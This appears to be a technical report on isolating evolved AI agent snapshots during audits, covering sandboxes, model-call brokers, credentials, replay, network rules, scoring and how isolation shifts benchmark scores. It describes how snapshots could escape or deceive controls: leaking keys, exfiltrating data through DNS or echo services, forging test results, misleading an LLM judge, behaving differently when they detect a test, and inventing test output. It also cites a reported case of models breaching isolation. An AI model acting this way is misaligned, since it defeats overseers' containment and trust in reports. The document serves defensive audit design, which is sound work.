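Most snapshots don't need a graphics processor (GPU), because the language model runs elsewhere. The HyperAgents robotics tasks are an exception because their physics simulator runs on one. The loop gives those containers access to every GPU on the machine, and according to Mintlify only when the task's name contains "genesis", the name of the simulator. An auditor can restrict the container to one GPU.

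GPU access weakens a container's isolation because the snapshot can then send requests to the GPU's driver, a large piece of software in the host's kernel. The container's memory limit also doesn't cover the GPU's memory. gVisor can forward certain requests to NVIDIA's driver, but a bug in the driver could still affect the host.

Firecracker doesn't support GPUs, so the robotics snapshots need another option. Kata Containers with QEMU can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the driver then runs in the guest's kernel. Only one snapshot can use that GPU at a time, and the runner should reset it between runs so that no data remains in its memory.

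MicroVMs also need the processor's virtualization features. Most recent computers have these, but a rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine itself. To start another virtual machine inside it, the auditor needs nested virtualization, which only some providers and server types offer. Nesting adds overhead whenever the inner machine hands control to a hypervisor. Amazon avoided nesting for Lambda by running Firecracker on physical servers.

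gVisor can intercept system calls without these processor features, so it works on almost any Linux server. Another solution is to use the rented server itself as the boundary. The provider's virtualization then separates the snapshots from the runner, as long as the runner is on a different server.

### The cost for a whole archive

Testing 400 snapshots on 60 tasks each takes 24,000 runs. One extra second per run adds 6.7 machine-hours in total, and 30 extra seconds add 200.

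A runner might add thirty seconds to each run by reinstalling the snapshot's packages or by starting a full virtual machine with a standard operating system. Isolation that makes five minutes of local testing 10% slower adds the same amount. The standard Ubuntu kernel's 900 ms per run would add six hours in total.

The delay adds little to the cost of the audit. Docker charges $0.28 an hour for a cloud sandbox with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, so 200 hours would cost $56, compared with $2,400 for the model calls if they cost ten cents per run. The delay can still matter if the auditor has only one machine and wants the results soon.

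A runner can also prepare virtual machines before it needs them. Agache and colleagues use Little's law to calculate how many it needs, multiplying the rate at which the system needs new machines by the time each takes to start. To finish 24,000 runs in a day, a runner has to start 0.28 machines per second. If each takes thirty seconds to prepare, eight or nine should be starting at any moment.

Reusing machines would save more time but could spoil the results. Lambda keeps a customer's program running between requests, and Agache and colleagues give an example in which a counter keeps its value from one request to the next. If an audit reused machines this way, a snapshot could carry notes, altered files or background processes from one task into another.

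The auditor can avoid most of the start-up time by giving each snapshot one virtual machine and each task a new container inside it. Starting 400 virtual machines at thirty seconds each takes 3.3 hours. The 24,000 containers add about 1.3 hours at Docker's 195 ms each, for a total of 4.6 hours instead of 200. A snapshot that escapes from its container could interfere with its other tasks, but it would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host or another snapshot.

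## Model access, network, credentials and results

An agent built on a language model has to call that model, so it stops at its first step in a container with no network. An internet connection and an API key would solve this but undo much of the isolation. Anyone who has an API key can use it, and an agent that holds one can reveal it as well as use it (Jin, Guo and Cheung, *CapSeal*, 2026). Many snapshots will still try to read a key. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

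The auditor can keep the keys out of the container by using a broker, a trusted service outside the isolation boundary that holds them and makes model calls for the snapshot.

### One model call through a broker

Suppose a snapshot calls Claude through Anthropic's Python library. The library reads the provider's address from an environment variable, which the runner sets to a port inside the container, such as `http://localhost:13131`. The runner also supplies a dummy key, which the library requires. A small relay program listens on the port and passes each request to the broker through a Unix socket, a file that programs on the same machine can use to communicate. The runner mounts that file in the container, which still has no network access. gVisor blocks such sockets unless the auditor allows them, and Firecracker has a virtual socket device for the same purpose.

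Each run has its own socket, so the broker can charge the right run without trusting anything in the request. The socket doesn't identify which program in the container sent the request. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has this kind of broker, and UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* warns that by default any process in the sandbox can call it.

The broker first checks the model name. Inspect sends any name it doesn't recognise to the model chosen for the evaluation, and logs the requested name. This keeps old agents running, but the recorded score may have come from a different model than the agent requested. An audit broker should therefore refuse unknown names or mark the verdict to show the substitution. It should also refuse calls to the model that grades the snapshot, because the snapshot could use them to try out answers.

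Next come size and budget. The most a request can cost is

input tokens × input price + output limit × output price.

At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 50,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,096 costs at most $0.15 + $0.06 = $0.21. The broker reserves that amount before making the call and releases the unused part afterwards. If it only compared past spending with the budget, a snapshot with $0.30 left could send ten such requests at once and have them all approved.

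The broker also has to check the contents of each request, because model providers run some tools on their own machines. A request can turn on web search or code execution, and the provider will then go online on behalf of a snapshot that has no network access. It can also include the URL of an image to be downloaded outside the sandbox. Inspect's sandbox bridge withholds provider-run tools unless the evaluator grants them, and it accepts images and documents only if their data is in the request. It also drops almost all request headers, because a header can change billing or turn on beta features.

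Some providers store conversations and let a later request continue one by giving its identifier. If all runs share an account, a snapshot that obtains an identifier might be able to continue another run's conversation. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes a broker for model evaluations that refuses such requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, where all its callers share one store.

The broker adds the key only after these checks. The router in NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* first strips any authorization header sent from the sandbox. METR's broker also checks, before every request, whether it may send the key to the destination host. Without this check, an administrator who can edit a provider's address could point it at their own server and read the key.

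Finally, the broker calls the model, logs the request and reply, and returns the reply to the snapshot. The log should identify the run and record the exact model version and token counts. METR's log, for example, lets users group token use by job and task. The snapshot can't edit the broker's log, so the auditor can use it to check the snapshot's account of its model calls.

A broker can also change the snapshot's behaviour by accident. By default, Inspect ignores the agent's own temperature and output limit, because the agent may have tuned them for a different model. To keep the temperature of 1.0 when rerunning a DGM agent with its original model, an auditor can use the `forward_generation_config` option.

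The broker protects the key, but a hostile program in the container can still use the model until the budget runs out. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar proxy for healthcare agents, adds limits on the rate and size of requests. The snapshot can also send the provider anything it can read. Because the broker parses requests from the snapshot, it should run under its own account or on another machine, with no access to the verdicts.

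### Credentials for other services

Some tasks need a login for another service, such as a code-hosting site. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the agent writes a named placeholder in place of the secret, and a gateway fills in the real value after authorizing the call.

The gateway must also tie each secret to one destination. Otherwise a snapshot could send the placeholder to an echo service, a website that returns whatever it receives, and read the secret in the reply. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) includes two echo services in its tests for this reason. It also requires that the sandbox have no cloud identity. Rented servers often have an internal address that gives temporary credentials for the cloud account to any program that requests them, so an auditor who hides every key may still have left that address open.

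A throwaway account with no access to anything valuable is often simpler than either measure, if the task allows it.

### Live, recorded and local replies

The broker can get a reply from the provider, from a recording of an earlier run, or from a model on the auditor's own hardware.

Live calls come closest to how the snapshot ran while it evolved, as long as the provider still offers the same model. A provider can change a model without renaming it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. Each live call also costs money and sends the snapshot's prompts to an outside company.

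To replay an earlier run, the broker hashes each request, looks up the hash in that run's log and returns the stored reply. No request leaves the machine. *Chronicle* (2026) reports that full replay of six recorded failures made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times.

Replay fails when the snapshot sends a request that isn't in the log, which can happen even if its code hasn't changed. For example, an agent might run a project's tests and put the output in its next prompt. If the tests took 0.42 seconds in the original run and take 0.45 seconds now, the prompt differs by one digit and its hash doesn't match the one in the log. The auditor can mask times and temporary file names before computing the hash, but masking too much gives different requests the same hash.

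Even rare mismatches add up over a long run. If each request has a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a run with 30 model calls has only a 0.98^30 ≈ 55% chance of reaching the end.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how well runs repeat when the agent's actions stay fixed. They executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised that to 68. When Liu and Lu compared only database changes and test results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four, with one case unknown, so most of the gap came from printed output. Printed output matters because it usually goes into the agent's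 next prompt, where a difference would break the replay.

New experiments cause a bigger problem. If the auditor undoes a patch to see what it did, or gives the snapshot a new safety test, many of the requests will have no recorded reply. *Chronicle* deals with part of this by running new code at chosen points and serving the rest from the record. It also checks how many times the run calls each recorded function, but a count alone wouldn't reveal a call with different contents.

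The runner should stop at the first missing model reply, or switch to live calls and record where it did so. The broker shouldn't invent a reply, because the model's replies help determine the behaviour that the auditor wants to observe. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, does invent missing tool results. If a tool request isn't in the cache, the benchmark finds eight similar entries and has a language model write a plausible result, which it logs separately from the real ones. This may be good enough for testing a travel planner, but in an audit the evidence would include behaviour that resulted from invented replies.

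Replay is still worth trying first. If a rebuilt snapshot sends the same requests as the original run from start to finish, the auditor has good evidence that the code and its environment are intact. A matching score is much weaker evidence of the agent's ability, because the recorded replies reproduce any luck in the original run.

A local model can answer new requests without sending them to an outside company, and its parameters stay fixed. It suits snapshots that evolved with a model whose parameters are public, such as gpt-oss-120b, which Roesner and Kohno used in some runs. NVIDIA documents how to point its router at a local server, so the snapshot can keep using the same address. If the snapshot evolved with Claude, however, the local model replaces Claude with a different model, which can change an agent's score a lot.

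A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its parameters are fixed. A model server can save time by keeping its calculations for the start of one prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this caching can change the answers, so a score depends partly on what the server did earlier. In several configurations, agents took a different path in most episodes, though that doesn't always change the score. An auditor should turn the cache off if speed allows, and either way record the server program, its version, the format of the model's parameters and the cache settings.

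### Packages, data and network access

Many snapshots need packages from the internet, but the auditor can install these in an image before the audit. Installing a package can run its code, so the auditor should build the image in a disposable virtual machine with internet access but no keys or hidden tests. The runner then starts every task from the finished image with the network off. With Inspect's `--sandbox-prebuilt` option, an evaluation fails before any task runs if an image is missing.

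An image name such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to different contents next month. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains how to add the image's digest, a hash that fixes the exact version. `pip`'s `--require-hashes` option rejects any Python package file whose hash isn't on the auditor's list. If a snapshot's requirements file names a package without a version, the newest release from before the original run is probably the best guess, and the auditor should record it as a guess.

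Input data should go into the container as a copy or a read-only mount. Inspect blocks writable mounts of host folders by default, because an agent could use one to change the settings of later runs or plant a link that exposes other files. The `docker run` command shown earlier has a writable mount for `/work`, which a runner doesn't need if it copies the task in and the result out. Inspect requires Docker Engine 25 and Linux kernel 5.12 or later for read-only mounts, since on older versions a folder mounted inside a read-only one may stay writable.

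Some agents score lower without internet access, and some tasks require it. In those cases, the auditor needs an allowlist of destinations and a proxy to enforce it. The auditor puts the container on an internal network whose only way out is the proxy, so a snapshot can't bypass it. Setting the `HTTP_PROXY` environment variable alone isn't enough, because programs can ignore it. Node.js doesn't follow that setting, for example, so Docker had to write a small bridge program for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on Node.js.

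Name lookups also need a rule, because they can leak data even if the proxy blocks the connection. Before a program connects to `example.com`, it asks a DNS server for the site's numerical address. If a snapshot looked up `secret-text.example.com`, whoever runs the DNS server for `example.com` would receive the secret text. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted servers.

By default, Inspect generates a Docker configuration that turns the network off, but an auditor's own configuration file replaces it completely. If that file only sets a memory limit, for example, the container gets Docker's usual outbound internet access.

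Every service on an allowlist becomes part of the isolation boundary. The service processes requests the snapshot wrote and often has more network access than the snapshot, so a bug in the service can give the snapshot that access. A service that stores data can also carry it out of the sandbox or from one run to another. For example, an auditor might allow a code-hosting site so that agents can read documentation, but anyone with an account can also upload files to the site, and a snapshot's code may contain login credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

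A saved copy of the documentation is therefore safer than a connection to the live site. If a task needs a working service, such as a database, the runner can start a separate one for each run, give it no outside network access and delete it afterwards.

### Getting results out

The snapshot controls everything it outputs, so the runner has to read its results without trusting them. A suitable format is a small JSON file with a few expected text fields, such as an answer and a patch. Python's pickle format is unsuitable because loading a pickle file can execute code.

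Before opening the file, the runner checks that it is an ordinary file. If the snapshot has replaced `result.json` in a shared folder with a symbolic link, a runner that skipped this check could follow the link to one of the host's own files. The runner then reads up to a fixed number of bytes, parses the JSON and rejects unexpected fields or types. It never uses text from the file as a command or a file path. A short file can still crash a parser if it contains thousands of nested brackets, so the runner should also limit nesting. Inspect similarly rejects arguments nested more than 100 levels deep in calls to tools it runs on the host.

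Size limits can also lead to incomplete results. Inspect raises an error if a file is over 100 MB, but its built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output and still report success. A JSON result over that limit would lose its beginning and no longer parse, and a shortened log could be mistaken for a complete one. UK AISI advises writing large results to a file.

A strict format will also reject some honest answers, as happened to the first HyperAgents agent on the paper-review task. The runner should keep the raw output and count format errors separately from wrong answers.

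### Where the scorer runs

The scorer and the hidden tests stay outside the snapshot's sandbox. If the answer is a number or a short text, the scorer can compare it with the correct answer on the host. Coding tasks are harder to score because the scorer has to run code that the snapshot wrote. The runner stops the snapshot's container, starts a fresh one from the original image, applies the snapshot's patch, adds the hidden tests and runs them there.

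NVIDIA describes an evaluator that runs the tests in the same sandbox the agent modified. This saves time, and it may be the only practical choice when the agent produces a configured machine rather than a patch. But the agent could have replaced the test program or left a process running that changes the results.

Even in a fresh container, the patch runs alongside the tests and could make them report success. To prevent this, the scorer can keep the correct answers outside the container, send inputs to the patched program and compare the outputs itself. This doesn't work for many test suites because they call the project's functions directly. For these, the scorer should restore the original test files and settings after applying the patch, and check that the expected number of tests ran. These steps stop simple forgeries, but a more sophisticated patch could still interfere with the test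 program in memory.

Either a slow program or a broken sandbox can cause a timeout. UK AISI documents a field that gives the reason, so a scorer can count a slow program as a wrong answer and exclude sandbox failures from the score.

The scorer should use ordinary code wherever code can establish a fact, such as whether a file changed. Other questions, such as whether an agent refused a harmful request, may need a language model as the judge. The snapshot's output may contain text aimed at the judge, so the judge should have no tools, just as a model that reviews patches should have none, and the scorer should accept only a few fixed labels from it. Marking the output as quoted data helps, but the output may still mislead the judge. People who review the logs should see the output as plain text, and UK AISI recommends turning off the rendering of model content in Inspect's log viewer.

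### What Inspect runs inside and outside the sandbox

UK AISI describes Inspect as running outside the sandbox and sending commands into it. Setting `sandbox="docker"` creates a container, but agents, tools and scorers written for Inspect run in the evaluation process, and only the work they request through `sandbox()` runs in the container. An auditor who imports a snapshot as an ordinary Inspect agent therefore executes its code on the host.

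Inspect has two bridges for agents written with other tools, and they put the snapshot in different places.

| Part | `agent_bridge()` | `sandbox_agent_bridge()` |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot's code and tools | Inspect's process on the host | Sandbox |
| Model keys | Host, within the snapshot's reach | Host, outside the sandbox |
| Scorer's own code | Host | Host |
| Web search run by the provider | Outside the host | Outside the sandbox, only if the evaluator grants it |

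UK AISI warns against using `agent_bridge()` with a model that may try to bypass controls. The same caution applies to an archive of unreviewed snapshots, so the auditor should use `sandbox_agent_bridge()`.

A scorer in Inspect can run commands in a sandbox, by default the same one the snapshot has just used. For hidden tests, the auditor can define a second container for the same task and have the scorer copy the patch and tests there. With networking off in both, the snapshot can't reach the second container.

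Inspect can also give the snapshot access to tools that run on the host. By default, it executes a call to one of these tools only if the model proposed that call with the same arguments, and only once per proposal. The snapshot's code can't call the tools by itself, but it writes the prompts that lead the model to propose calls, so each tool still gives the code an indirect way to act on the host.

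Inspect logs model calls directly, but its record of the commands the snapshot runs in the sandbox comes from the snapshot's messages to the model, which can be false. UK AISI recommends an agent written for Inspect when the evaluator needs a reliable record of tool calls, but that would replace the snapshot's harness, which the auditor wants to test. The auditor can instead use a container or gVisor and log from outside it which programs start. If the transcript includes a test run but no test program started, the model probably invented the result, as the DGM's models sometimes did.

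## How isolation changes evaluation scores

A snapshot can run without errors in a sandbox and still score differently than it did in its evolution loop. Fidelity is how closely its behaviour in the sandbox matches its behaviour in the loop. Poor fidelity usually lowers the score, because something the agent relied on is slower or missing. It can also raise the score, for example if the audit machine has more memory than the loop's containers had. When a snapshot's score differs from its recorded score, the auditor has to find out how much of the difference comes from the sandbox.

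### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) is the most direct measurement of how resource limits affect agents. Infrastructure noise means score differences caused by the machines and their settings. The study used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with recommended memory and processor power.

Anthropic ran the tasks on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes has two memory settings for each container, the amount it reserves and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. The team then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The table shows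 the three settings for which Anthropic gives error rates.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising container resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented infrastructure errors in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics itself can still finish.

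The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs produced the Terminal-Bench figures, and the study compared resource limits rather than types of isolation. The results still suggest that a careless memory setting could lower or raise an audit's scores by several points.

Identical limits can have different effects in a container and a microVM. Docker's `--cpus 2` option restricts processor time, but a program that checks the number of cores usually still gets the host's total. On a 64-core server, a test runner that starts one worker per core would start 64. At 100 MB each, they need 6.4 GB and exceed a 4 GB limit. In a microVM with two virtual processors, the same test runner starts two workers and passes.

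Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task. They treat a change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun all trials, so an auditor shouldn't compare scores from before and after such a change.

### Slower file access and refused system calls

Slow file access lowers a score mainly by pushing a command or a whole run past a time limit. Suppose an agent's shell tool stops any command after 120 seconds, and a project's tests took 100 seconds in the loop's container. The tests still finish in time if isolation makes them 10% slower, but at 30% slower they take 130 seconds, so the tool stops them and the agent gets no result. Because the average slowdown doesn't reliably predict the effect on the score, the auditor should check the loop's logs for commands that already came close to a limit.

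A refused system call usually produces an error in one tool. For example, Docker's default filter blocks the call that `perf`, a Linux profiler, uses to read the processor's performance counters. An agent that has to speed up a slow program would need another way to find the slow part. But many programs automatically switch to an alternative when a call is refused, and the score doesn't change.

Agents may also cope better than expected when they can't run tests. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, hid the programs for running tests from two coding agents on 30 tasks. One agent solved 19 tasks, compared with 17 when it could run the tests, and the other solved 17 both times. The sample is small and the runs came from different sessions, so this is only weak evidence that hiding these programs is harmless.

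### Network access and package versions

An agent that needs downloads scores lower with the network off, and the way the connection fails also affects the score. In a container with no network, a download fails at once. Behind a firewall that silently discards traffic, `pip` waits 15 seconds by default and retries up to five times, so an agent can lose a minute and a half before it gets an error.

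Internet access can also raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose real fixes are online. If the loop allowed access and the audit blocks it, the audit's lower score may be the better measure of what the agent can do. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stating a network policy for each type of task and logging retrieved sources where live lookup is part of the work.

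*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for setting up software environments, allows partial network access through a logged proxy that permits package registries. Agents can still install packages, but a registry can also contain answers. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug in a Python library could download a later release that contains the fix and copy it. The auditor would have to check the proxy's log for such downloads.

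Different package versions can raise or lower a score, because a new release may fix a bug the agent would have hit or break a command it relies on. A new release can also break the hidden tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of them caused by outside packages that had changed since the benchmark's release. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking stayed almost the same. The repairs also covered unclear instructions and faulty tests, so changed packages explain only part of the rise.

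An auditor can catch many of these problems without any model calls by grading each task twice, once with its known correct patch, which should pass, and once with an empty patch, which should fail. Nguyen did this for 580 tasks before running any agent and removed one that passed with an empty patch.

### Code that detects its environment

A snapshot can detect many signs of where it is running. Docker puts a file named `/.dockerenv` in its containers, a virtual machine usually shows up in the processor information, and a dummy API key or a local model address suggests a broker. An agent may check for an innocent reason, such as to skip an installation step that fails in containers. It could also behave better when it detects a test. The score can rise or fall as a result, and nobody seems to have measured how often evolved agents do this.

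The static capability list can include reads of such files and variables, but a language model may also recognise a sandbox from an error message, even if the code contains no check for one. Keeping user names, folder paths and environment variables the same in both environments removes some of the clues. If a snapshot checks for `/.dockerenv`, the auditor can create an empty file at that path in a microVM and see whether the behaviour changes.

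### The closest comparison across sandboxes

No published study seems to have run the same evolved snapshots under several types of isolation. Nguyen comes closest, but the coding agent in that study was not evolved. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on 24 tasks.

| Where the agent ran | Tasks solved out of 24, by run |
|---|---|
| Hosted notebook | 4 and 4 |
| Workstation without a sandbox | 3 and 5 |
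| Workstation in containers | 3, 2, 4 and 3 |

The counts show no sign that containers lower scores, but only a very large effect would have been detectable, because two runs without a sandbox differed by two tasks, or 8 points. The notebook also had different hardware. AI agents built the test kit, ran the experiments and checked the results, and a person approved the use of machines and the release.

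Because of a fault that the scores didn't reveal, the model received different text in the runs without a sandbox than it did in the notebook. The name the workstation gave the model caused the agent framework to label tool results differently. Nguyen confirmed the difference by rebuilding the prompts and comparing their lengths with the server's records. An auditor should therefore compare the prompts that the broker logs in the two environments before comparing scores. Such differences may not matter much. Nguyen later tested four of them on 231 tasks and detected no change in scores, with the largest estimated effect a drop of 2.1 points (95% interval −4.4 to +0.4).

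### Why evolved agents may depend on their limits

An evolution loop can keep some edits that raise the score only because they help the agent stay within the limits of the loop's environment. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a loop that counts timeouts and sandbox crashes as failed tasks. The editing agent's prompt tells it to work out why runs timed out and suggests storing "environment quirks" in the evolved agent's long-term memory.

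Over ten iterations, this loop raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% at the high reasoning setting. The same harness gained only 2.3 points at the medium and extra-high settings. Lin and colleagues partly attribute the smaller gains to the step budget and time limit, which the loop had fitted to the high setting. At extra-high, more runs hit the time limit.

The researchers didn't test that explanation separately. The 7.3-point gain came from the best of ten versions, chosen by its score on the same tasks, so it was likely to shrink somewhat in any new measurement. The harness also gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points with three models from other companies, so much of its improvement did transfer.

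Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They ran a version of the same loop on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, the evolved harness scored 63.2%, the same as the original. With only 34 test tasks and two runs of each, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points. It tested the harness on new tasks but in the same environment, so it doesn't show how a change in isolation would affect the score.

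Their examples of edits, which come from a variant that adapts the harness to a single task, are more relevant to isolation. For `compile-compcert`, in which the agent builds a compiler from source, the edits added an instruction to install a particular version of the Coq proof assistant and gave shell commands more time. Both changes would fail in an audit with no network and a shorter time limit. Anthropic reports that agents solved the same task more often with extra memory.

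Evolution can also produce larger gains that don't seem to come from fitting to limits. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, the single-task variant raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5, mostly through tools the agent wrote to examine the screen. How much isolation lowers a snapshot's score probably depends on which kind of edit the snapshot has accumulated.

An auditor can test for this dependence by running both the original agent and the evolved one in both environments. Suppose the evolved agent falls from 50% to 42% under isolation, and the original from 20% to 18%. The gain from evolution shrinks from 30 points to 24, so 6 points of it depended on the first environment. The evolved agent also lost a larger share of its score than the original did (16% compared with 10%), so its higher starting score doesn't fully explain its larger drop.

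### Running a paired comparison

The auditor measures how isolation changes scores by running the same snapshots on the same tasks in two environments. The recorded score can't replace either run, because it comes from a different time and selection may have inflated it.

1. Build a reference environment with the loop's own limits, packages and network access, on a disposable machine that holds no keys or hidden tests. The other environment is the sandbox planned for the audit. Use the same broker and model version for both.
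2. Choose the snapshots and tasks before seeing any results, and check every task with its correct patch and an empty one in both environments.
3. Run each snapshot on each task once per environment, with all runs mixed in one queue, so that a slow hour at the model provider affects both.
4. Run everything in the reference environment a second time, in the same queue, to measure ordinary variation.
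5. Record environment failures separately from agent failures.

Choosing the tasks in advance matters because dropping some after seeing the results can make a useless change look useful. Nguyen simulated a rule meant to approve a useless change at most 2.5% of the time. When the simulated researcher dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results, the rule approved useless changes 32% to 41% of the time. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) accepts repeated, paired live runs as a form of control if the agents face matched conditions.

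As an invented example, take ten snapshots and 50 tasks, which make 500 pairs of runs.

| | Passes in the sandbox | Fails in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the reference environment** | 210 | 30 |
| **Fails in the reference environment** | 12 | 248 |

The snapshots pass 240 runs (48.0%) in the reference environment and 222 (44.4%) in the sandbox, a gap of 3.6 points. McNemar's test uses only the 42 pairs whose outcomes differ. If isolation had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, giving about 21 on each side. The test statistic is

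(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. An exact calculation gives 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points, so the loss could be trivial or substantial.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they probably aren't, because the snapshots share inherited code and tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one task needs `perf`, and all ten snapshots pass it in the reference environment and fail it in the sandbox. Without that task, the split is 20 to 12, the statistic falls to 2.0 and p rises to 0.16. Isolation broke that task, but there is no clear evidence of a general loss across the other 49. The auditor should repeat the calculation with each task, project and snapshot family left out in turn.

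### What the repeat run must show

Repeating the reference run shows how much scores vary when nothing changes. Suppose the second reference run passes 238 times, with 21 pairs lost since the first run and 19 gained. Chance then changes about as many outcomes as the sandbox did, but almost equally in both directions. The sandbox's 30 losses and 12 gains are hard to explain by chance, so isolation is the likely cause, especially since the sandbox run also scored well below the second reference run.

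Suppose a repeat of the reference run loses 29 pairs and gains 13, a drop of 3.2 points with no change in the environment. The first run was then probably lucky, and the auditor has no good reason to blame the sandbox for a lower score. More repeats in both environments would settle whether the sandbox affects the score.

Scores can vary widely between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which implies that roughly 112 of the 500 outcomes change by chance. A 3.6-point gap would then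 mean that 65 outcomes changed in one direction and 47 in the other, which gives a McNemar statistic of 2.9 and a p-value of 0.09.

A small loss therefore takes many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures depend on the tasks and the model, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises estimating the variation locally before treating a small difference as real.

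Much of the variation in scores comes from a minority of tasks. When Nguyen ran an unchanged agent eight times on 128 tasks, it failed 83 every time and passed 10 every time, so all the variation came from the other 35. An auditor with a small budget can use the loop's logs to choose tasks that agents solve only some of the time, but the result applies only to tasks of that kind.

Even a convincing gap doesn't show what caused it. To find the cause, the auditor changes one setting at a time, such as the memory limit, and reruns the full set. Rerunning only the 30 lost pairs would be misleading, because some of them would pass the second time by luck.

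### Sorting the failures

Auditors can use logs to narrow down the cause of a failure before any further runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends first deciding whether the failure arose in the task or environment, the recorded evidence, the evaluator or the agent, and looking for a more specific reason only if it arose in the agent. In a snapshot audit, the runner can assign a first label based on what it finds.

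| What the runner finds | Label |
|---|---|
| The sandbox didn't start, or the model provider didn't reply | Environment failure |
| The run hit its memory or time limit | Limit reached, cause undecided |
| A refused system call, blocked connection or missing package before a wrong answer | Possible environment failure, for a person to check |
| The known correct patch also fails | Task or scorer failure |
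| None of these | Agent failure |

Runs that reach a limit are the hardest to label. A snapshot may time out because it is stuck in an endless loop, which is the agent's fault, or because it needed ten more seconds. To label these runs, the auditor can repeat them several times with three times the limit, while keeping the original result in the score. If the provider had an outage, the runner should repeat both runs in the pair, because repeating only the failed one would give its environment an extra chance.

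Leaving out every environment failure can make an agent look better than it is, since most of the runs that Anthropic's strict limit killed would have failed anyway. Suppose 20 of the 500 sandbox runs in the example ended in environment failures. The score is 44.4% if they count as failures and 46.3% if they are left out, and the auditor should report both. To compare a new score with a recorded one, the auditor should use the loop's own rule. Lin et al. and Wang, Zhu et al. both count a sandbox crash as a failed task, so an auditor who left crashes out could report a gain that comes only from the change of rule.

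## Choosing an isolation level and testing that it holds

An auditor chooses an isolation level based on what the snapshot needs to run and what it could reach if the boundary failed. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) treats isolation as three separate questions: which tools a model can use, how well the host is protected, and what the model can contact over the network. Strong isolation in one area doesn't make up for weak isolation in another. For example, a microVM with an open internet connection protects the host well, but a snapshot inside it can still send its files anywhere.

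### The decision table

The table assumes that every model call goes through a broker. "Only this run" refers to a machine that holds no keys, held-out tests or verdicts, and that the auditor erases after the run.

| Snapshot needs | Host holds | Isolation level | What the audit gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls only | Only this run | CPython on WASI | Threads, subprocesses and many compiled packages |
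| Model calls only | Keys, tests or verdicts | CPython on WASI, inside a container | Threads, subprocesses, many compiled packages and a little start-up time |
| Shell | Only this run | Container with the network off | Downloads during the run, and protection from kernel bugs |
| Shell | Keys, tests or verdicts | MicroVM with the network off, or gVisor if the machine can't run one | Downloads, some speed and, with gVisor, some programs |
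| GPU | Only this run | Container with one GPU | Protection from bugs in the kernel and GPU driver |
| GPU | Keys, tests or verdicts | Kata Containers with QEMU and a whole GPU, or a separate computer | Parallel runs on that GPU |
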